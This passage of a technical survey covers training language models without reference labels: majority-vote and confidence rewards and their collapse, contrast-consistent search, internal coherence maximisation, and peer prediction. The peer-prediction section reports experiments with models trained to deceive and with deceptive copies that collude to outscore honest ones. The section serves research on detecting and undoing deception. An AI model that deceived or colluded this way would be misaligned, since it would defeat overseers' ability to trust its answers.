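Labelling a random fifth of the questions was hardly better than using no labels, because much of the training signal still came from wrong majority answers. Training on that fifth alone worked better. CARE achieved 71%, 55% and 88% of the additional gain from full labelling on the three models, in order of size. It even beat a method that used the true gap to choose which questions to label but kept all the remaining majority answers, so discarding doubtful questions matters as well as choosing which to label.

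A 20% budget is still about 3,400 labels. The method also relies on the classifiers detecting when the majority is wrong, which may be harder for obscure facts than for mathematics.

### Cheaper labels and better keys

Programs can produce many labelled questions from one. *VeRA* (2026) turns existing mathematics problems into families of variants, with a program that computes the answer to each. Experts found no errors in 209 generated variants and 11 restatements of existing problems. If errors in the variants are independent, this gives 95% confidence that their error rate is below 1.4%. But variants in one family share an answer program, so a single bug could affect them all, and counting each family only once raises the limit to 2.0%. Making problems harder was less reliable, with 1,733 of 2,299 harder candidates passing the first audit and another 454 passing after repair.

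When a program can't calculate the answers, as in law or social science, developers can collect questions and answers from the web. Nemotron-CrossThink (He, Zuo and colleagues) converts such material into multiple-choice questions so that a program can check the answers without new human labels. But the labels come from whoever wrote the web page and may repeat a common misconception. Multiple choice also makes lucky guesses more common, since a model guessing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time.

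Better verifiers, such as model graders, can make existing labels more useful, and proof checkers need no answer key. Models can also help find mistakes in an answer key. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents ran the tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment on each task. The researcher marked 200 tasks as broken, while teams of five engineers marked 249. OpenAI says such flaws were previously too costly or impractical to find at scale.

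An even simpler check is to review the questions that nearly all models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used this check on several statistics exams and found wrong answer keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high school exam. People need to review only a few questions, but the method misses any wrong key that several models agree with.

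## Rewarding the model's agreement with itself

A developer who has questions but no reference answers can still use reinforcement learning, by rewarding the answer the model gives most often or most confidently. This requires only computing time. The rewards use no information from outside the model, so they favour correct answers only where the model already tends to give them.

### Votes and confidence as rewards

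The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025 and applied to the unlabelled questions of the tests themselves. The model answers a question several times, and the most common final answer, â, serves as the reference answer:

r(y) = 1 if the final answer of y is â, and 0 otherwise

Everything else works as in RLVR. If a wrong date for Ingrid Solheim's birthday wins the vote, training makes that date more likely. Researchers call this kind of reward "majority-vote", although the winning answer may get far fewer than half the votes.

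Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model computed while writing an answer. Let pₜ be the model's distribution over the vocabulary at position t, yₜ the token it wrote there, and T the length of the answer in tokens.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) |
| Negative token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Sequence probability | Π pₜ(yₜ) |

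The entropy H(p) = −Σ p log p is 0.69 when two tokens have equal probability and 0.06 when one of them has 99%. KL(U ‖ pₜ) measures how far the distribution pₜ is from U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the entropy reward and found that models trained on it reasoned better. Zhao and colleagues introduced the self-certainty reward the same year in a method called Intuitor.

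### What the reward does to one question

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He and colleagues work out where a majority-vote reward leads. Training has the same objective as with human ratings, except that β now multiplies the penalty for moving away from the current model, so a larger β means weaker optimisation. The ideal solution therefore multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling. The reward is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for every other, so if the winner starts with probability p, it ends with

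p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives a simpler form:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the winning answer's odds by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is right. With β = 1, an answer that starts with 40% of the probability rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two, and 93% after three.

He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1. They call this sharpening and extend the argument to confidence rewards. In practice, training takes a single gradient step before the next vote. This moves the model only part of the way to the formula's result, so the formula gives an upper limit on how fast sharpening happens.

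Sharpening can raise accuracy a great deal without changing the model's most common answer to any question. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on 70 of 100 questions, with half of the samples, and gets a fifth of the samples on the other 30. A single sample is then right 41% of the time on average. After complete sharpening, it is right 70% of the time. But sharpening also worsens calibration. A model that gave 9 June a probability of 40% now gives it nearly 100%, so its probabilities no longer show that it was unsure.

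### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 mathematics problems of DAPO-17k, once with true labels and once with majority votes. On three sets of contest problems, voting matched or beat true labels early in training. After that, the answers of the model trained on votes became more consistent but less accurate. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of samples for five rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

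The five rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Sequence probability made answers too short because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. The entropy and average log-probability rewards made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Adding 300 repeated tokens with almost no entropy to a 100-token answer cuts its average entropy by about three quarters.

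Some models train for much longer than others before they collapse. With majority voting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning did not collapse during the run. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training with true labels. He et al. suggest using a short run without labels to choose a base model, which took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with labels.

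They measured collapse by reward accuracy, the share of samples whose reward matches the reward a true label would give. Reward accuracy can be high even when training harms the model. Suppose 16 samples contain one right answer, four copies of a wrong answer that wins the vote, and 11 other wrong answers. The 11 other wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 69% of the rewards are accurate, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. *TRUER* (2026) reports this pattern in majority-vote training on mathematics problems, where rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the reward errors late in training.

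To look at sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using the log-probability reward. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right in only three cases, from wrong to right in two and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it started with.

But training on one problem could also correct the model's answers to others. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward sample was usually wrong and trained on each separately. In every case, the model began to solve two unrelated problems that it had previously got wrong. In another test, they trained on 32 problems where the most common answer was wrong. By step 100, none of the most common answers matched the answer key, yet accuracy on two sets of contest problems had improved.

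Some of these gains may come from better output formatting. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that models trained on their own confidence improve at first because they learn to present answers correctly, a skill in which base models have much room to improve. In one later experiment with true labels, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight training steps.

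### Whether wrong votes cancel across a batch

In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the most common of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems before TTRL and 85.2% afterwards. Training could not have beaten the model's original votes if it only sharpened each question separately.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches. One training step adds up the updates from hundreds of questions and applies the sum to parameters they all share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch they examined, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of these.

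To compare the two kinds of training, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − h) G_true + E

G_true is the update that true labels would have given on the same samples, and E is at right angles to it. The shrinkage h is the share of G_true that voting leaves out, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection R, the length of E divided by the length of G_true, measures how strongly voting pushes the model in a different direction.

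The size of R depends on how vectors add up. The squared length of a sum of B vectors contains B terms that pair each vector with itself and B(B − 1) terms that pair different vectors. If the directions are unrelated, the second group averages out and the length of the sum grows with √B. If the vectors share a direction, the length eventually grows in proportion to B. Applying this to the wrong votes and to the true updates gives

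R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1) ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1) ρ_g]

where ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, B is the number of questions in the batch, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one question's error and one question's true update. The alignments ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far the errors, and the true updates, point the same way from question to question. They are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical vectors.

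Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong in a batch of 256 questions, errors and true updates are equally large, and the true updates have an alignment of 0.02. If the errors are scattered (ρ_e = 0), R² is 0.3 / 6.1, so R is about 0.22. If the errors have an alignment of 0.04, R² is 0.3 × 4.03 / 6.1, so R is about 0.45. Without shrinkage, the errors turn the update by about 13 degrees in the first case and 24 degrees in the second. As the batch grows, R falls towards zero with scattered errors, but with aligned errors it never falls below 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42.

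Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities on mathematics problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the true updates had an alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average true update, within the margin of error.

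The comparison leaves out questions on which the samples were all right or all wrong, because true labels give no update there. Majority voting often does give an update on these questions, because it rewards the most common wrong answer when every sample is wrong. Including them raised the misdirection at the start of training from 0.43 to 0.75 but hardly changed the average direction.

### Flipping labels at random or by a rule

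Wilson and colleagues ran the clearest test of the batch argument. They corrupted true labels by flipping the right-or-wrong verdicts, either at random or for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the estimated cosine between the average corrupted update and the average true update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

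| Share of verdicts flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error, and the random column's figure at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval. The random column can be derived as follows. Flipping a reward r of 0 or 1 with probability ε makes its expected value (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε, so the expected update is the true update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. When ε is 30%, the expected update is 40% as long as the true one.

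The negative value in the last column means that the length rule also reversed the useful part of the update, so a pattern shared across questions can do more harm than misdirection alone. Krestnikov found the same difference between random and rule-based errors in pretraining text. A reward based purely on response length had a cosine of −0.42, while the self-certainty reward had a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for length.

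Training with votes and training with true labels produced different models, even though the steps were nearly identical. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways on the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 had risen by 24 points with votes and 26 with true labels. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers had risen by 3 points with votes and 10 with true labels. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from the model giving its favoured answers more consistently, as the sharpening account predicts. Doubling the batch did not close the gap between the two models, so misdirection within single steps can't explain it.

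Training on majority votes corrected some of the model's wrong majority answers. Of 66 difficult test problems whose majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority answer afterwards, about three times the rate expected from drawing new samples alone. Votes on these 66 problems were not used in training, except possibly for a few problems that overlapped with the training set.

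### How a small shared bias takes over

Because training problems update the same parameters, unrelated errors can cancel out, but a bias common to many problems can build up. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses this to explain why He and colleagues saw collapse when they trained on 512 or more problems but not when they trained on 32 or 128.

In Ding's model, each question has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the log-odds of plus on question i are

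zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i. The parameter v affects all of them, as a general preference for small numbers might, and λ sets the strength of that effect. If the model votes with three samples, the average push on the log-odds is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of plus. The push is zero at p = 50% and otherwise favours the leading answer.

Suppose half of the questions favour plus and half minus, so that their pushes on v cancel. A chance imbalance then moves v slightly towards plus. While p is between 21% and 79%, this makes the questions that favour plus push harder and those that favour minus push less, so v moves further. Once questions are more certain than that, the effect reverses and the imbalance shrinks. Training on more questions gives each one a smaller share of the updates, so the questions stay undecided for longer and the imbalance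 has more time to grow. The model collapses into giving every question the same answer when the number of questions exceeds roughly

N = C / (λ² ln[F_max / F(a)])

where a is the initial size of the log-odds, F_max = 0.096 is the largest value of F, and C depends only weakly on the initial noise. Ding's simulations put C at about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and favoured answers that start at 62%, the formula gives about 510 questions, and in simulations half of the runs had collapsed at 536. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Well above it, accuracy fell to 50% while the vote reward approached its maximum. The match with He and colleagues' range of 128 to 512 has no significance, because Ding chose λ freely, and doubling it would divide the threshold by four.

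Ding also trained a small network without labels to decide which half of a six-digit string has the larger sum. A version designed so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed. Adding such a parameter back caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this setting. The best method for predicting which runs would fail used the network before training and was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed another shared pattern instead. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

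### How far the accounts conflict

The sharpening theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote. Wilson and colleagues show that updates from other questions can change which answer wins, and some of He and colleagues' own experiments suggest the same. The theorem therefore describes a single question well, but it does not prove that majority voting can never correct a mistake.

The evidence for the batch argument comes from much shorter training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps, so their results don't rule out a collapse hundreds of steps later. Over nine steps, the average cosine similarity between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true updates. The errors added up slightly faster than unrelated ones would, which hints at how a collapse might begin. Ding's model shows how a small shared component could grow, but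 nobody has shown that this is the component that grows in a real language model.

The accounts lead to different advice about data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, because errors may accumulate when training returns to the same ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, however, small sets were safest. That experiment cannot settle which advice is better, because every run had 600 steps of 32 problems. The model practised the problems in the smallest set 600 times each and those in the largest about once, so the number of problems and the amount of repetition changed together.

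The choice of model matters under either account, as it did in the weak-supervision experiments by Rahman and colleagues. In results that Wilson and colleagues collected from earlier papers, voting on separate training questions achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from true labels.

### Votes on matters of fact

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where many questions require the same skills. An update that teaches the model to check its algebra can therefore fix its answer to a problem even when the vote on that problem was wrong. The model can't use a general skill to work out when Ingrid Solheim was born, so training on other questions won't teach it the right date, even if a wrong vote on her birthday does little harm to its other answers. Wilson and colleagues expect true labels to have their largest advantage where one misconception affects many questions, but they did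 not test this.

The effect of voting depends on what the model has already learned. If it gives the correct date, 14 March, a probability of 30% and spreads the rest thinly over other dates, voting selects the correct date. If it has learned 4 March from a faulty transcript, voting reinforces the mistake. If it knows nothing and guesses uniformly, there is only a 28% chance that any date repeats in 16 samples. In the other 72% of cases, every date gets one vote, and the tie-breaking rule of Wilson and colleagues rewards the first date sampled. Training then turns a harmless lack of knowledge into a preference for an arbitrary date. Voting teaches the model to abstain only if "I don't know" is its most common reply.

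Repeated samples often share a factual error, so a unanimous vote can be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three new samples for each trivia question that a model had answered incorrectly. In this small test, all three repeated the error for four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) drew 25 samples per question from five open models on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and future events. Taking the majority answer gave no consistent improvement over a single sample. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the majority answer in only 2.9% of cases, so sampling with more randomness is unlikely to correct a mistake that the samples share. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 5.7%,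 far below the 50% expected from guessing. That figure exaggerates the problem because the exam's organisers had kept only questions that leading models got wrong.

Votes also often settle on a wrong answer when questions are harder and have more options. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) studied votes on GPQA's science questions. If every question had been equally difficult for the model, at most 0.6% of votes would have settled on a wrong answer in three of the four conditions tested. The observed share was 42% to 60%, because a model's errors concentrate on particular questions, where sampling more answers doesn't help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as difficulty rises.

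Polling different models has a similar weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question about Colombian law wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

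These studies measured votes without training on them. In *Hi-TTRL* (2026), majority-vote training on GPQA raised the accuracy of two Qwen models, from 2% to 24% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 3% to 37% at 4 billion. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the untrained models probably failed to give a readable answer most of the time. The smaller model ended no better than chance, and learning the answer format could explain much of the larger one's gain too. Training on self-certainty instead brought the smaller model to only 7% and the larger to 9%.

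In the most direct training test on factual recall, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Llama models write several short biographies of each person and several answers to each medical question. GPT-3.5 split every text into claims and turned each claim into a question, which Llama 1 7B answered 20 times. Each claim's score was the size of the largest group of matching answers. The researchers averaged the scores over each text, treated the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred, and trained on these preferences. For comparison, they also trained on preferences based on agreement with Wikipedia. The table shows average claims per text for Llama 2 7B on new people and medical conditions.

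| Training | Biographies: right / wrong claims | Biographies: share right | Medical answers: right / wrong claims | Medical answers: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Agreement among samples | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| Agreement with Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |

Rewarding the model's agreement with itself removed more than half of the wrong claims in biographies and reduced the number of correct claims by less than one per text, as one would expect if invented details vary from sample to sample while the facts the model has learned stay the same. Rewarding agreement with Wikipedia instead removed about as many wrong claims and increased the number of correct ones by 40%. In medicine, the benefit of self-agreement was smaller, and for the older Llama 1 model the number of wrong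 claims rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.9.

The score can also be high for a false claim, because it measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether its answers match the claim in the text. If a biography describes Solheim as a nurse but the model answers "schoolteacher" in 19 of the 20 samples, the false claim still scores 0.95.

Tian and colleagues collected the scores once, before training, so unlike in TTRL, training could not reinforce the model's answers as they changed. They also chose well-known people and common conditions with Wikipedia pages, for which a model's most frequent answer is more likely to be right. The result shows that rewarding self-agreement can train a model to leave out details it is unsure of. None of these studies tested hundreds of steps of majority-vote training on obscure facts, where a collapse like the one in mathematics could make a model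 highly confident in dates it had previously only guessed.

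## Consistency, peer prediction and debate

Majority voting compares a model's repeated answers to the same question. A developer without reference answers can also compare answers to different questions, compare answers from different models, or have a strong model argue its case before a weaker judge. These methods reward a property that true answers should have, so they also reward false answers that have it.

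### A statement and its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for truth in a model's internal states rather than in its output. CCS relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right answers to a question such as "Was Ingrid Solheim born in March?" It adds "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to another, and records the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) at the end of each copy. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" copy's activation, and does the same for the "No" copies, so that the added word no longer separates them.

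A probe, here a small linear classifier, turns the activations into two probabilities: p₊ that the "Yes" copy is true and p₋ that the "No" copy is true. Training adjusts the probe, but not the model, to minimise the average of

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probability of 0.5 for both copies would satisfy this term, so the other term penalises uncertainty. That pair gives a total loss of 0.25, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The loss is 0 whether the probe is certain that she was born in March or certain that she wasn't, so it can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored better on the test labels.

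Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained on labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy stayed above 82%, so the model's activations still contained information that its answers no longer reflected.

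Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and write h = 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This proves that such a probe exists, but not that training will find it or that a linear probe can express it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" to half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS was then no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs it perfectly separated the prompts by which word they contained. When the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each film, the probe learned Alice's opinion.

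The consistency rule may have contributed little even to the original results. In 2023 Emmons pointed out that taking the direction in which the paired activations differ most works 97% to 98% as well as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the method's unstated assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" has been removed, the most prominent remaining difference must be the model's knowledge.

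### Labels that predict one another

CCS uses one relation within each question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a relation between questions. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of true-or-false labels from which a pretrained model can predict each label given all the others. The score of a set is

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

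where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, I counts contradictions between labels, and α is a weight, initially 50.

Suppose the claims are "5 × 8 = 40", "5 × 8 = 45", "6 × 7 = 42" and "6 × 7 = 48". The labels true, false, true, false match correct arithmetic, so the model might give each label a probability of 90% after reading the other three. The sum of the logarithms is then −0.42, and U is −21. The labels true, false, false, true follow no obvious pattern, so the model might give each only 30%, which makes U −241. But labelling every claim true is also easy to predict. If the model gives each of those labels 95%, the predictability term is −10. Subtracting 4 for contradictions (the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice) makes U −14, which is higher than the score for the correct labels.

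ICM therefore repairs contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks a claim, assigns the label with the highest probability under the model given the existing labels, and checks for contradictions. For each contradictory pair, it tries all permitted combinations of labels and keeps the one with the highest score. It accepts the new set if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, it still accepts the set with probability e^(−d/T), so that the search does not get stuck on early mistakes. T shrinks as the search proceeds. The developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

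The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning, with CCS for comparison. The tasks are to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judge answers to TruthfulQA questions, and choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). For Alpaca, each provided label came from one crowd worker, and each test label came from a vote among four people.

| Task | Provided labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
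|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM also matched true labels, with about 80% accuracy, at identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five hired annotators averaged 60%. In a larger test, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding.

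ICM can only find a concept already salient to the model, meaning one the model readily uses to tell examples apart. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task pointed to that preference.

### Later tests of internal coherence

In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, asked how much of ICM's success came from its search. They prompted a model with its own earlier predictions as examples, repeated this, and corrected contradictions after each round. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels achieved 91% to 99% of the gain from reference labels. Even examples with random labels achieved 53% to 93% of the gain available from prompting, probably because they showed the model what kind of answer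 to give. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, reference labels added roughly another 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly stayed level or collapsed to near chance. (They did not test ICM itself at that size.)

They also found a leak in the experiment on TruthfulQA, the task closest to factual correctness. The consistency rule required two answers to share a label exactly when their true labels matched, so the rule contained information from the answer key. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule required them to share a label. A model that recognised London as a capital would label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. The 90.9% result therefore overstates what coherence alone can do.

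Shrivastava and colleagues used the published code and settings but could not reproduce two of the other results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples, and a developer without ground-truth labels would not know when to stop.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, related probes and the repeated prompting method, but not ICM, on harder versions of the tasks. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to grow with how noticeable the distraction is to the model.

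Something similar happened without a planted distraction when the researchers tested whether the methods could tell if political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct. For nearly every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on a set in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. No label-free method ranked the safe command higher more than 75% of the time. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

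The methods also failed to recognise questions without a factual answer. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgments, their scores were almost as extreme for the judgments as for the solutions. Combining several probes, or adding some easy labelled questions, helped only in some cases.

Testing a model on a wider set of related facts may be a better check of consistency. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly in all 30 samples. Misleading context lowered its accuracy to 33.8%. They then measured how firmly the model held each fact by multiplying how often it got the fact right by the geometric mean of its accuracy on neighbouring facts, such as other events in the same person's career. If the model always gets the main fact right and gets three neighbours right 90%,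 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.69. Among consistently answered questions, pressure from simulated peers lowered accuracy by 17.6 points for the top 35% by this score and by 28.8 points for the bottom 35%. But calculating the score still requires labels, because the correct answers for all the neighbours must be known.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers designed it to get honest reviews from people whose opinions nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models in work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. Several models answer the same question. A judge, usually a much smaller model, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without seeing a second model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's score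 is

log P(peer's answer | this answer) − log P(peer's answer)

Each model takes each role in turn. The judge needs to know how answers relate to one another, but not which one is true.

Suppose Solheim was born in either March or June, and the judge considers the two equally likely. Two models have read separate copies of the register, and each copy is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If both models answer honestly, their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if its answer matches its peer's and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if it doesn't. An honest model therefore averages 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45, or about 0.07. The table gives the average score for other strategies.

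| What the models do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.07 |
| One is honest and the other always says "March" | −0.07 for the other |
| One is honest and the other reverses its answer | −0.21 for the other |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.07 |
| Both honestly repeat the same copy, and the judge knows it | 0.69 |

The middle rows illustrate the guarantee. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher score on average. The proof assumes that all the models and judges share beliefs about how likely each combination of honest answers is, and that the judges report their probabilities honestly. A logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, gives the judges a reason to do so.

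A second theorem allows beliefs to differ if they all come from one population and the differences are bounded. Honesty is then approximately optimal, with probability 1 − δ, when the number of models and the number of judges are both at least

(16K/ε) · log(K/ε + |A|/δ)

where K is the sum of the two bounds on how much beliefs can vary, |A| is the number of possible answers, and ε is the most a model could gain by lying. With K = 2, two answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this calls for about 1,300 models and as many judges. The training experiment used four models and one judge, so its success is an empirical finding that the second theorem does not explain.

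### An 8-billion-parameter model and a tiny judge

Qiu and colleagues damaged Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of Llama, one of them told to deceive, answer questions from 85 subjects, and used the 135-million-parameter SmolLM as the judge. They used the scores to build 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring ones. The model regained most of its lost accuracy. Asking a judge to rate the answers directly worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

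The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo deceptive training but does not show that it makes a normal model more accurate.

Smaller judges often worked better because they can solve fewer questions themselves and have to rely more on a second answer, which widens the difference between helpful and misleading answers. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter judge and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, but direct rating by the larger judge had a higher correlation of 0.24.

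Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with accuracy by subject area and found a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, which is the kind of question this report is mostly about. They suggest that beliefs about how others will answer differ more outside the sciences.

### When the peers collude or share an error

In the example, two models that both reverse their answers score as much as two honest ones. The theorem rules out a gain from lying alone but not from lying together. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter judge, a copy that switched from honesty to deception on its own still lost on average, even when most of the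 others were deceptive. But when three of the four were deceptive, comparing the copies' actual scores did not reliably identify the honest one.

The method still worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, so it doesn't depend only on honest answers resembling each other. It also worked on a model that had learned to defend wrong answers persuasively in the RLHF experiments described earlier.

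A shared error is harder to deal with because the models that make it are reporting honestly. Two models that repeat the same faulty copy of the register always agree, so they score 0.69 for a wrong date, ten times the average for two independent readers. A model that had learned both the true date and its peers' mistake could score higher by repeating the mistake. The guarantee covers honest reporting of what a model has learned, whether or not what it learned is correct.

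### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the judge will make mistakes. A weak model labels the data and a stronger one trains on those labels, as a stand-in for people supervising a model that knows more than they do. The usual measure, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains, is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (best possible student − weak teacher)

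If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels but would reach 90% with true labels, the PGR is 0.5. A student can outperform its teacher if it already has the right concept and cannot easily predict the teacher's errors.

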